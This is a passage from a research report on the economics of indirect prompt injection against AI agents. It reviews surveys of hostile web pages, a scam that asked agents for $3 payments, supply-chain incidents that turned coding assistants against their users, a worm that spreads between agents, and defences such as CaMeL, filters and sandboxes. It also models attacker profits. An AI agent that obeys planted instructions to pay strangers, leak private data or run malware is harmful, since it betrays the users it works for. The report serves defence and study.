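The injections were also fairly ineffective. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages that contained them. Compliance peaked at 8 percent, for smaller models that received a page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the input included the page's layout. Because the trials used injections that people had put on the web, they are a better guide to current hostile pages than the Gray Swan contests, but they give little indication of what a skilled attacker could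 achieve.

In April 2026, Google reported on its search of several Common Crawl snapshots, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. It used software to find known phrases, used its Gemini model to assess whether each match was out of place, and had people check the results. Google found pranks, attempts to influence search results, and notices meant to keep AI agents away. It also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some to delete files, but most seemed to be experiments or jokes by individual website owners. It did not find many of the more advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that criminals had not yet used them on a large scale.

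The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple it in a year. But Google did not publish the number of malicious pages, so the increase could be small in absolute terms.

Three security vendors have published collections of cases without measuring how common such cases are. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, released one in March. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described Forcepoint's findings in April, and Zscaler published its collection in July.

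| Survey | Pages examined | Hostile content found | Aimed at data or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 9,676 pages, plus 2,046 from other sources | 13 of 15,387 injections sought data |
| Google | 2 to 3 billion per snapshot | No count | A small number sought data |
| Palo Alto Networks | Not given | 12 cases described | 6.2% of detections sought payments |
| Sewani | Not given | 10 sites | 1 site sought a key, 2 sought payments |
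| Zscaler | Not given | 11 sites | 10 sites sought payments |

The last three rows can't be used to estimate how common hostile pages are. Adding them up would count two sites twice, because one appears in both Palo Alto's and Forcepoint's lists and another in both Palo Alto's and Zscaler's. The companies also chose which cases to describe, which is probably why theft looks so much more common in their collections than in the count by Khodayari and colleagues.

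Some of the cases look less serious on closer inspection. The site that Sewani classifies as stealing a key, a kind of password for software, also mentions the hidden prize that players look for in hacking competitions, so it may be a puzzle. The site that Palo Alto and Forcepoint both list had instructions for agents to send $5,000, a sum that few people would let an assistant spend without approval.

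In December 2025, Palo Alto found a page advertising a product with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. They targeted software that an advertising company might use to reject scams. If they had worked, ordinary shoppers would have lost money. Palo Alto knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded. It reported that 9.5 percent of the injections it detected had a similar aim, though its chart gives 5.5 percent. The higher figure is probably right, since it brings the chart's total to almost 100 percent.

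Sewani argues that similar wording on several sites points to organised tools, not isolated experiments. Khodayari and colleagues also found a lot of reuse, with 54 patterns accounting for 95 percent of all injections. But most of the people who wrote the injections in their data were website owners with no apparent interest in theft. People also copy jokes and anti-scraping notices from each other, so reuse alone is weak evidence of organised crime.

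### A scam that asked agents for three dollars

The larger of the two campaigns Zscaler reported is the best example so far of an attempt to make money from strangers' agents. Ten sites linked to one account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offered fake services and asked for small payments. One posed as software documentation and told agents to buy a $3 licence. The other campaign used a single site that impersonated a cryptocurrency service and tried to get AI systems to recommend it.

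Zscaler tested the payment scam on an agent it had built with no spending limit. The agent paid when it ran on 4 of 26 models, two from Meta and two from Google. In the test of the impersonation site, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the fake site as genuine in one set-up. No model did so when it could also see the real site.

Zscaler overstates this as "measurable real-world impact", since the agent and its money were simulated, though the sites were real. The share of models that paid, 15 percent, also doesn't show how many users' assistants would be taken over, because most people use a few popular models and many assistants cannot pay for anything.

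The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the small amount the site requested, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. Nobody has therefore confirmed a loss, but the site also accepted cards, so the scam may still have succeeded.

An attacker would need about 6,700 payments of $3 to recover the $20,000 fixed cost from the earlier example. The real cost was probably much lower. A few simple websites are cheap to run, and SC Media notes that the code had the many comments typical of AI-written programs. If the whole campaign cost $300, it needed only 100 payments to break even.

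The scammer also used the same page to ask human programmers for payment. The scammer could therefore have added the instructions for agents to an ordinary fraud at almost no extra cost, and would have lost very little if no agent obeyed. This kind of crime may start this way, with criminals who are reluctant to pay for a new method adding it to one they already use.

### Signs of growing interest

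Two reports from the summer suggest that attackers became more active after Google's survey. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that cybercriminals were developing tools to target AI agents this way. When many criminals can buy the same tool, they share the fixed cost, so each needs fewer victims to break even. Sales of such a tool would not prove that the buyers make money, because the seller profits even if the tool works poorly.

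SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point detected about five times as many indirect prompt injections in May 2026 as in March. These injections made up nearly 1 percent of all the prompts the company observed.

That is more than a thousand times the eight pages per million that Khodayari and colleagues found. The two numbers measure different things, and one prompt to an agent can include many documents. The companies that pay Check Point to inspect their prompts may also be unusually attractive targets, and their own security tests might set off its detectors. False alarms could explain much of the rest, since Khodayari and colleagues rejected about half of their initial matches and Google found that most of its early ones were harmless. The fivefold rise is more informative than the 1 percent because some of these problems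 would have affected both March and May, but a change in the detector or in the customers could also have produced it.

In October, *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another way for planted text to make an agent act against its user. An agent that can run programs gives an attacker more than the contents of a mailbox, because malware can remain on the computer after the agent finishes its task.

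### Attacks with victims

The clearest case of thieves using their victims' own AI tools came in August 2025. Attackers published poisoned versions of Nx, a popular set of programming tools, on npm, the public library from which JavaScript programmers download code. These versions were available for a few hours. When a programmer installed one, it looked for AI coding assistants on the machine and told them to help find valuable files. It then posted the stolen data on GitHub, where researchers counted more than a thousand collections.

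This is evidence that criminals will make a victim's assistant do the searching. It doesn't show that assistants obey strangers' messages, because the attackers already had a program running on each machine and no assistant had to mistake an email or a web page for its user's request. Some of the assistants refused to help. The AI tools were useful to the attackers, but the theft would have worked without them because the program could steal certain passwords itself.

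Attackers have also tampered with add-ons, which give an agent new abilities. According to SmarterArticles, the research group Invariant Labs showed in April 2025 that a hostile add-on could send a user's entire WhatsApp history to a stranger. That September, Koi Security found an email add-on, downloaded about 1,500 times a week, that secretly copied users' outgoing messages to an outside address. The hostile code was in the add-on itself, so even an agent that ignored every injected instruction would have leaked the mail.

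In July 2025, an attacker came closer to a mass hijacking by slipping an instruction to delete files and cloud resources into an official add-on for Amazon's coding assistant. Programmers had installed the add-on nearly a million times, and because Amazon distributed it, reaching that many agents took the attacker almost no effort. Amazon said that no customers lost anything, apparently because the attacker had made a mistake in the code.

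In February 2026, an attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline, another coding assistant, and people downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours. A researcher who had warned Cline about a weakness said the attacker exploited it by planting a message for an AI agent that helped run the project. If so, hijacking one agent was enough to reach thousands of computers. The unauthorised version installed OpenClaw, which is not malicious in itself, so the attack looks more like a demonstration than a theft.

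More such attacks followed. That same month, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a worm that targeted developers through npm and AI tools. The magazine later covered Zscaler's findings in Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026).

An attacker who uses a software package instead of email does not depend on an agent opening a message, because every machine that installs the package runs its code. Programmers' assistants also tend to have wide permissions, and programmers' computers often hold passwords to company systems. However, the attacker has to compromise a package that people trust, and the attack reaches mostly programmers. None of these incidents involved a single email or web page that made thousands of ordinary users' assistants search the users' private data.

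### Little profit or little detection

One explanation for this thin record, favoured by Google, is that hijacking assistants has not yet been worth the effort. In its view, these attacks used to be difficult, and the hijacked systems often could not reliably carry out harmful actions. Google expects this to change as agents become more capable and criminals automate more of their work.

Herley's argument about spam supports the same conclusion, since a cheap and profitable attack should produce many attempts. Surveys of the public web in late 2025 found few, and most came from pranksters and website owners. Lyne and MacColl's view that criminals seldom innovate while their old methods still make money would also explain the low number.

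The other explanation is that hijackings happen unnoticed. A hijacked assistant uses its own login and normal tools, so the theft can look like ordinary work. Ars Technica reported that when Varonis tested its first attack on Copilot, the security software companies install on their computers did not detect the theft. Palo Alto concedes that defenders know little about which injections succeed. If a thief uses a stolen password months later, the victim may well blame an old data breach.

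Surveys of web pages also miss email, the most obvious route into an assistant, as well as private documents and workplace chats. Google's survey left out most social media too. A campaign that used only email could be large and still add no pages to Common Crawl.

A campaign's chance of staying secret depends on its size. If each takeover independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leading somebody to notice, trace the cause and publish it, a campaign with 100 takeovers has a 90 percent chance of staying secret, while one with 10,000 would almost certainly come to light. If the chance is only one in 100,000, even the larger campaign would probably stay secret. The lack of known cases is therefore decent evidence against enormous campaigns but poor evidence against small ones, such as a spy targeting a few dozen officials.

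Whether anyone notices an attack also depends on what the attacker takes. An extortionist has to contact the victim, and unauthorised payments appear on a bank statement, so both crimes give victims a reason to investigate. Quietly copying documents doesn't, so undetected spying seems much more likely than undetected mass fraud.

Security companies have a commercial interest in reporting alarming counts, and Palo Alto, Forcepoint and Zscaler all end their articles by describing how their products help. That interest also makes their silence about mass hijacking informative. Documenting thousands of hijacked assistants would be very good advertising, so it would be surprising if several companies had found such a case and not published it.

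Assistant vendors have better data in their server records, and less reason to publish it. Microsoft presumably searched such records before stating that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, but outsiders cannot check how thorough the search was.

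## Estimating the size of a campaign from published figures

Outsiders cannot search the vendors' server records, but they can estimate how much harm one campaign might do by putting published figures into the profit formula. Suppose someone sends the same message to ten million people. The table lists each input's source and reliability.

| Input | Value | Basis | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients (N) | 10 million | Chosen for the example | Guess |
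| Exposure (x) | 1% | User counts, which give only an upper limit | Guess |
| Takeover rate (p) | 0.5%, 8.5% or 50% | Gray Swan's Arena contest and reruns of its attacks | Measured, but in artificial conditions |
| Gain per takeover (g) | $10 | An estimate for trading agents | Guess |
| Fixed cost (F) | $20,000 | The contest's prize pool, as a loose check | Guess |
| Cost per recipient (c) | $0.0001 | Reported spam prices | Fair, but from 2008 |

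The exposure estimate is probably high. If 40 million people had a capable agent, they would equal about 1 percent of the more than 4 billion people who use Google's Workspace apps, but the message must also arrive and the agent must read it. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) finds that 45 percent of employees regularly use AI on their work devices, which is much higher, but this figure includes people who only ask a chatbot questions.

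The $10 gain comes from Wang and Saxena, who found that false news could make each trading agent place about $16,000 in orders. They estimate that someone with capital and a broker could earn about $10 per agent by trading ahead of those orders, but their attacker has neither. A mailbox thief would make money differently, so the $10 figure is only a placeholder.

The assumed cost of $100 per million recipients is better supported. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) cites a retail price of just under $80 for sending a million spam emails.

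### Why the answer varies a hundredfold

Ten million recipients at 1 percent exposure give 100,000 exposed agents. The campaign costs $21,000 in total, whatever the takeover rate.

| Takeover rate | What the rate measures | Takeovers | Break-even gain | Profit if g is $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | All attempts on the most resistant model | 500 | $42 | −$16,000 |
| 8.5% | All attempts on the least resistant model | 8,500 | $2.47 | $64,000 |
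| 50% | Reruns of successful attacks on the model they had beaten | 50,000 | $0.42 | $479,000 |

Each row uses the same multiplication. In the tests by Dziemian and colleagues, the lowest and highest rates are both for one model, Claude Opus 4.5. The lower rate includes failed drafts that no attacker would send, while the higher one covers only attacks that had already worked in the same scenario.

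A mass mailer would send a chosen message to agents working on unfamiliar tasks, so neither rate fits. Suppose the message works only on the market leader's assistant, which has 46 percent of users, and only when the agent's task resembles the one the attacker practised on. If that is true of one agent in ten, the 50,000 takeovers fall to about 2,300. The one in ten is another guess, and the true share could be much smaller.

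Phishing tests on people show the same gap between an average message and a chosen one. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied ten fake phishing emails that a large healthcare organisation sent to its staff. Each of the 19,789 employees received one a month for eight months. The least successful email got 1.8 percent of recipients to click, while the one about vacation policy got 30.8 percent. The median exercise fooled 10 percent, but 56 percent of employees clicked at least once during the study.

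Verizon's report puts the median click rate for simulated phishing emails lower, at 1.4 percent, according to the company announcement *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Help Net Security, 2026). Two reasonable measurements of a typical click rate still differ sevenfold after two decades of phishing research, so it is not surprising that estimates for agents differ more.

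### What happens before an agent reads the message

The contest rates apply only once the hostile text reaches the agent. Most bulk email never gets that far, as Kanich and colleagues showed by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in some of its messages so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. Of the three campaigns they studied, one sold medicines and two offered fake electronic postcards to trick people into installing Storm's software, which the researchers replaced with a harmless program.

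| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails addressed | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Purchases or installations | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Purchases or installations per 10 million emails | 0.8 | 38 | 56 |

About 8 percent of the people who visited the two postcard sites ran the program, but the emails led to about 38 to 56 infections per ten million sent. Applying the 8 percent figure to all ten million emails would have given an estimate of 800,000. Even the lowest estimate for agents, 500 takeovers, is about nine times the higher of those two rates.

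Filters probably explain much of the loss. Kanich and colleagues had Storm send spam to their own test accounts. A commercial filter at their university let 0.131 percent of the pharmacy emails into the inbox, and Gmail let in 0.007 percent. If the ten million messages in the example got through at the university filter's rate, about 13,100 would arrive and exposed agents would read 131 of them. The three takeover rates would then give fewer than one, 11 and 66 takeovers.

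These filters faced crude advertising from computers that were often already on blacklists. A hostile message to an agent might look like ordinary correspondence, and text on a web page does not pass through a mail filter. Filters may also have improved since 2008. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against using their conversion rates to justify assumptions about anything else. Their study is therefore better evidence that losses along the way can be enormous than of how large they would be for agents.

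Heavy filtering also makes the cost of sending matter again. With 11 takeovers at $10 each, the attacker earns $110 and spends $1,000 on sending, so a larger campaign would lose more. The pharmacy campaign would have lost money too at the retail price for sending, because it produced $2,731.88 in sales and its emails would have cost more than $25,000 to send. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's owners were advertising for themselves and so did not pay that price.

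The contest also ran without the filters and classifiers that normally surround some of the models, because Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch them off. In most of Anthropic's coding tests, such safeguards cut the attack success rate by a factor of three to seven. A fivefold cut would reduce 8,500 takeovers to 1,700.

Even early detection may come too late to prevent most takeovers. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) followed phishing websites that imitated a large financial company. An average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last, and defenders detected it about nine hours after the first visit. By then, 62 percent of the visits had happened. If agents followed that pattern and the vendor immediately blocked every remaining copy, the 8,500 takeovers would fall only to about 5,300.

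To cut takeovers by 90%, the vendor would have to act before a tenth of the exposed agents had read the message. Always-on agents could make this harder because they may read a message within minutes of its arrival. Some of the people who clicked on Storm's pharmacy emails took a week or more to do so.

### What the prize pool suggests about cost

The contest offered $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or about $4.60 per success. The prizes come to 15 cents per attempt. At that rate, a success cost about $29 against Opus 4.5 and $1.70 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant model.

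These figures leave out most of the labour. Participants made an average of 585 attempts each and won an average of $86. If every attempt took one minute and a skilled person charged $50 an hour, the work would have cost about $226,000, or $26 per success. A criminal would also have to pay for the models that Gray Swan supplied.

The larger problem is that most of the successful attacks suited one scenario, while a mass campaign needs a message that works in many. Dziemian and colleagues found only five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. The $40,000 in prize money works out to $8,000 per group, or the full $40,000 for the one group that was widely reusable. The assumed fixed cost of $20,000 therefore looks reasonable for a message that has to work on strangers' agents, even though it is thousands of times higher than the $4.60 figure.

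### Which input matters most

The next table starts from a middle case and changes one input at a time. The middle case uses the contest's average success rate of 3.2 percent, which gives 3,200 takeovers and a profit of $11,000.

| Input changed | Worse for the attacker | Profit | Better for the attacker | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover rate | 0.1% | −$20,000 | 50% | $479,000 |
| Recipients | 1 million | −$16,900 | 100 million | $290,000 |
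| Exposure | 0.008% | −$20,700 | 6% | $171,000 |
| Gain per takeover | $0.10 | −$20,700 | $43 | $117,000 |
| Fixed cost | $40,000 | −$9,000 | $5 | $31,000 |
| Cost per recipient | $0.0008 | $4,000 | $0.000008 | $11,900 |

The lowest takeover rate is roughly the rate at which single attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in September. The highest exposure is the share of Microsoft 365 seats with a paid Copilot licence, and the lowest is that share reduced to account for messages blocked by the university's 2008 spam filter. The ten-cent gain is what criminals once paid for access to a hijacked computer. Sending costs range from Herley's break-even figure to roughly what legitimate bulk mailers charged in 2008.

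The $43 gain assumes that one takeover in 1,000 exposes a company to extortion. Verizon reports that 69 percent of ransomware victims did not pay and that the median payment was $139,875, so each such company would bring in about $43,000 on average. Those victims suffered a full break-in, and a company might pay much less to protect the contents of one mailbox.

The takeover rate changes the dollar estimate most. Exposure is at least as uncertain, with a 750-fold range compared with 500-fold for the takeover rate, and the evidence for its range is weaker. Researchers have run millions of attempts to measure how often models follow instructions in hostile text, but nobody has published how many real agents would read such a message with the necessary permissions. The number of recipients also affects the estimate, but the attacker chooses it.

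The attacker in the middle case can lose at most $21,000 but could gain hundreds of thousands. If one campaign in 20 reached the 50 percent takeover rate and the other 19 earned nothing, the average profit would still be about $4,000. In the phishing attacks that Oest and colleagues studied, the largest 10 percent accounted for 89 percent of the victims, so an average describes few campaigns well.

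### Why the estimate exceeds the known losses

No public record confirms a mass hijacking by email or web page near this scale. The OECD entry that mentions financial losses gives no amount. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists*, a post by the makers of a security scanner, counts at least six incidents in 18 months in which attackers drained funds from AI agents that manage cryptocurrency. Those agents held money that a thief could take directly, so the cases are weak evidence about ordinary mailboxes.

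The middle case fits this record with a small correction. Its income is $32,000 and its cost is $21,000, so the profit disappears if exposure, the takeover rate or the gain is about a third lower than assumed. The case with 50,000 takeovers is harder to reconcile with the record, because its income would have to fall by a factor of 24.

The estimate of either exposure or gain could be off by that much. A filter like the university's would cut exposure more than 700-fold, and a hijacked agent worth no more than a hijacked computer would bring in a hundredth of the assumed $10. The takeover rate could also be far below 50 percent on unfamiliar tasks. Detecting the campaign as quickly as phishing is detected could not close the gap, because it would remove less than half of the takeovers.

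Exposure was also lower until recently. If it grew as fast as Microsoft's count of daily Copilot users, which rose more than fivefold in a year, a middle-case campaign run a year ago would have lost about $14,600. This would explain why there were few attacks in the past, but it gives little reason to expect few next year.

The formula also assumes that someone attempts the attack, but criminals may do better by using the same ten million emails for ordinary phishing. At a click rate of 1.4 percent, those emails would bring 140,000 people to a fake website. Oest and colleagues found that at least 7.4 percent of visitors later suffered fraud, which would mean about 10,400 victims, compared with 8,500 takeovers in the example. The phishing victims have already lost money, while a thief who has hijacked an agent still has to find a way to profit. Both calculations ignore spam filters, and the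 phishing figure combines rates from different groups of people. Even so, phishing has the advantage that nearly everyone who reads email is a possible victim, while perhaps one person in a hundred has an exposed agent.

Security experts have overestimated this kind of income before. In 2008, the press widely quoted an IBM researcher's claim that Storm's spam earned "millions and millions of dollars every day". Kanich and colleagues estimated that its pharmacy campaign, one of its two most common, brought in about $7,000 a day. Storm was still a serious nuisance, and a campaign against agents could also do great harm while earning little. If the attacker in the example hijacked 500 agents and lost $16,000, strangers might still have the private data of 500 people.

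## Which defences cut the attacker's profit most, and who pays for them

The attacker's income is N × x × p × g, so halving the exposure (x), the takeover rate (p) or the gain (g) reduces it by the same amount. In the middle case with ten million recipients, halving any one of the three turns an $11,000 profit into a $5,000 loss. Defences differ more in how easily an attacker can get around them and in how much useful work they stop the assistant from doing.

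### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

A vendor can lower the exposure, x, by removing one of Willison's three conditions for data theft, for instance by selling a mail summariser that cannot send anything. Useful assistants tend to meet all three conditions, so researchers have looked for ways to keep all three but separate them inside the agent.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can reliably meet this standard with current language models, so they propose six more limited designs.

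The simplest design lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions but never shows it the results, so they cannot mislead it. A customer-service bot built this way can, for example, send a customer a link to their last order. Another design makes the agent commit to a plan before it reads any outside data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and write one email to the boss's address. Malicious text in a calendar entry cannot add a second recipient, though it can still change what the email says.

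An agent can also give each document to a separate model that has no tools. If the user asks the agent to send this month's invoices to the accountants, each model outputs only whether its file is an invoice. An attacker who plants a hostile file can get that file sent to the accountants, but no others.

Willison's "dual LLM" design, from 2023, uses one model to plan and act and a second to read untrusted text. The planning model can pass on the second model's answers but can't read them. A stricter version has the planning model write a complete program in advance. The remaining design deletes the user's request before the model answers. It mainly guards against hostile users, so it does little for victims of a mass mailing.

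### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 while working with Google DeepMind, is the best-known program-writing system. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in a chat channel and tell him the meeting is at three.

1. The planning model sees only the request and the list of tools. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message there.
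2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the chat messages and stores them where the planning model cannot see them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
4. The software labels the address with where it came from and who may read it. Before sending anything, it checks the labels against a written policy and allows or refuses the action.

A hostile chat message may cause the second model to return the wrong address, but it cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never reads the message. The policy deals with the wrong address, for example by blocking sends to any address that came from an untrusted source.

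When data are combined, anything derived partly from untrusted text is labelled untrusted (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*). Labels also limit who may receive the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, a summary of both may go only to Bob and Carol.

David C argued that a language model has nowhere to put the barrier that stopped SQL injection. CaMeL puts the barrier in the software around the model, so a more persuasive message does not weaken its protection against added steps.

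### What the separation costs

CaMeL's main drawback is that it leaves many tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran it on AgentDojo, a widely used test with 97 harmless tasks and, in this version, 629 attacks. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that, with the model it tested, CaMeL usually retrieved the information but stopped before doing what the user wanted. Both papers propose rival systems and may not have set up CaMeL as well as its creators would. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from this type of defence at up to 30 percent of tasks.

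CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A better planner can anticipate more of what the program will encounter.

But no planner can anticipate a step that appears only in the untrusted text. A user who asks an assistant to work through a to-do list that a colleague emailed wants it to follow the instructions in that email. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks in which the agent must change its plan along the way and follow helpful instructions, such as a request to log in first. With each of the four models in its main comparison, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks.

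Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this sort of replanning, while all of AgentDyn's do. The share in ordinary office work is probably somewhere in between, and how much CaMeL reduces an assistant's usefulness depends on that share.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are another hard case, because they normally look at the screen after every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do if, say, a cookie banner appeared. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo. With the defence, the agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance that leading models achieved without it. A hostile page could still mislead the model that looked at the screen and steer the agent into a harmful branch of the plan.

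Several designs from 2026 try to recover the lost work:

- Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tell the planner which rules apply and let it ask the user to vouch for a whole document. A to-do list with ten items then needs one approval instead of ten. Their agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier system, but a user who vouches for a hostile email removes the protection.
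- Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, let an agent keep acting after it reads untrusted text, but with fewer privileges. It completed about twice as many workplace-chat tasks as CaMeL when both enforced policies.
- *Twin Agent* (2026) lets short, screened hints reach the model that acts. Its security assumes that nobody can easily fit a working attack into such a small space.
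- Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's plan before it runs, so an unsafe plan fails before the agent has spent money on it. The check can also reject some safe plans.

Zhou and colleagues also simulated the worst case by forcing part of the agent to obey every injected instruction. With policies on, the system resisted all 735 injections with each of four models, but it completed only 294 to 351 of the 735 tasks, compared with 494 to 558 without policies.

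CaMeL's guarantee also fails when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent notifications. The first two treated a hostile database entry as data. But the coordinator included the entry in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as an instruction from its user.

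In a larger test with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent of the time when each agent had its own copy of it. None succeeded once Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents pass trusted instructions and untrusted data separately. A 0.2 percent success rate would rarely make a mass campaign profitable, but it shows that a vendor cannot assume a product is safe just because each of its parts is.

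### Training and filters

Developers lower the takeover rate, p, by training models to ignore instructions in outside text, or by adding filters that scan for them. Training has greatly reduced the rate in the best models, which still complete the user's tasks.

A filter has to tell hostile instructions from the many harmless ones that an agent needs. The next table shows how several defences did on AgentDyn with GPT-4o, an older model. The figures for Kairos come from *Kairos* (2026) and the rest from Li and colleagues. The last column assumes that each defence would cut takeovers in the middle case by the same proportion as it did in the test.

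| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 37.8% | $11,000 |
| Marking outside text (Spotlighting) | 55% | 27.6% | $2,400 |
| Filter (PromptGuard2) | 60% | 27.2% | $2,000 |
| Stricter filter (PIGuard) | 10% | 1.7% | −$19,600 |
| Checking actions (Kairos) | 52% | 1.7% | −$19,600 |
| Fixed program (CaMeL) | 0% | 0% | −$21,000 |

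PIGuard and Kairos stopped about the same share of attacks, but PIGuard blocked so many useful instructions that the agent could do little work. Kairos blocks a harmful action and tells the agent to carry on with the user's request, though it still reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 55.5 to 37.1 percent.

Li and colleagues conclude that training is the more practical approach. Their evidence is a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist injections, which completed 55 percent of tasks, compared with 10 percent for the original. However, attacks succeeded 9.0 percent of the time, only slightly less than the original's 11.9 percent. The result therefore supports the trained model's usefulness more than its security.

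*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them, although most had first been reported as near perfect. AgentDyn uses one standard attack by default, so its results for filters and trained models are probably too favourable.

### Making a hijacked assistant worth less

Lowering the gain, g, protects people even after a message has fooled the model. The obvious way to do this is to require the user's approval before the assistant sends data or spends money. This would stop most thefts if people read every request carefully, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired users approve unsafe actions. Zhou and colleagues note that coding agents often ask people to approve long, opaque commands.

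Too many approval requests can also make people switch the protection off. Zhang and colleagues, who built AgentWorm, found a complaint from an OpenClaw user who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and then loosened the settings. It makes more sense to ask only about unusual actions, such as sending private data to a new address.

A delay can work without asking the user anything. Suppose a vendor holds an assistant's first payment to any stranger for a day, and users or banks cancel half of the fraudulent ones in that time. If all the attacker's income came from these payments, the average gain would fall from $10 to $5, and the attacker would lose $5,000 in the middle case. If the payment is in cryptocurrency, the hold has to happen before the money leaves.

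*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) measures how a payment defence changes the return from cheating merchants in x402, a system that agents use to pay for online services. Without the defence, attackers' return on investment ranged from 17 to 610 times, depending on the AI model involved. With it, the projected return fell below break-even for every model, and a typical request took 2.8 percent longer. This fraud is different from hijacking, but researchers testing other defences could usefully measure the attacker's return too.

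Planting decoys, as Herley suggests, could also lower the gain. Suppose that in the middle case one hijacked mailbox in ten contains a login worth $100, which gives the average gain of $10. If the vendor planted a convincing false login in each of the other 2,880 mailboxes, and the thief spent $20 of labour testing each one, testing them would cost the thief $57,600, more than the campaign's income of $32,000.

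A thief who could test logins automatically would lose much less to decoy logins. However, trying a decoy would also alert the vendor that someone had been in that mailbox. The decoys would have to stay out of the user's own searches, which is difficult when the user and the thief search through the same assistant.

### Ending a campaign early

A vendor can fix a hosted assistant for everyone at once, but it first has to notice the attack. Being able to compare many accounts helps it do so. If it inspects a random 1 percent of agent sessions and recognises every hijacking it sees, it has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the first 300 takeovers. In the middle case, those 300 are less than a tenth of all takeovers. If the vendor blocked the message at that point, the attacker would have earned $3,000 and spent up to $21,000.

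A company that used the same method on its own staff's agents would have only about a 10 percent chance of noticing ten hijackings. Central detection is therefore much better at stopping mass campaigns than small ones. Users lose some privacy, since the vendor's software has to examine what their assistants do with their mail.

### Isolation that nobody switches on

AgentWorm failed completely when OpenClaw ran the agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated container whose contents disappear when the session ends. The worm has to change the agent's saved settings to survive a restart, and the sandbox discards those changes. The worm failed with all four models, three delivery routes and three harmful tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested.

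Limiting which commands the agent could run stopped the harmful tasks but hardly affected the worm's spread. The worm still installed itself in 75 percent of trials and passed itself on in 70 percent, compared with 79 and 76 percent without the limits. Infected agents could still spread the worm without carrying out the harmful tasks, and would carry them out as soon as an owner relaxed the limits.

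None of the 50 configurations that Zhang and colleagues found online used the sandbox or limited commands. Of the 36 that were saved backups, 29 required a login to reach the agent, so their owners had thought about security. But a login does not stop this worm, because it arrives through conversations that the agent already takes part in.

The sample is small and covers only people who publish their settings. Even if it were random, finding none in 50 would be compatible with a true share of up to about 7 percent. But the result fits what happened with Code Red, when most owners failed to install a free patch. Zhang and colleagues want OpenClaw to turn the sandbox on by default and let owners opt out.

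*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) found that its own defences only slightly reduced speed and the number of tasks completed. A sandbox also discards changes the owner wanted to keep, along with those the worm made.

### What several layers add

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a paper for the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS), models what happens when defenders add layers and attackers add attempts. If each of n layers fails with probability q, the chance that at least one of N independent attacks gets through them all is

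1 − (1 − qⁿ)^N

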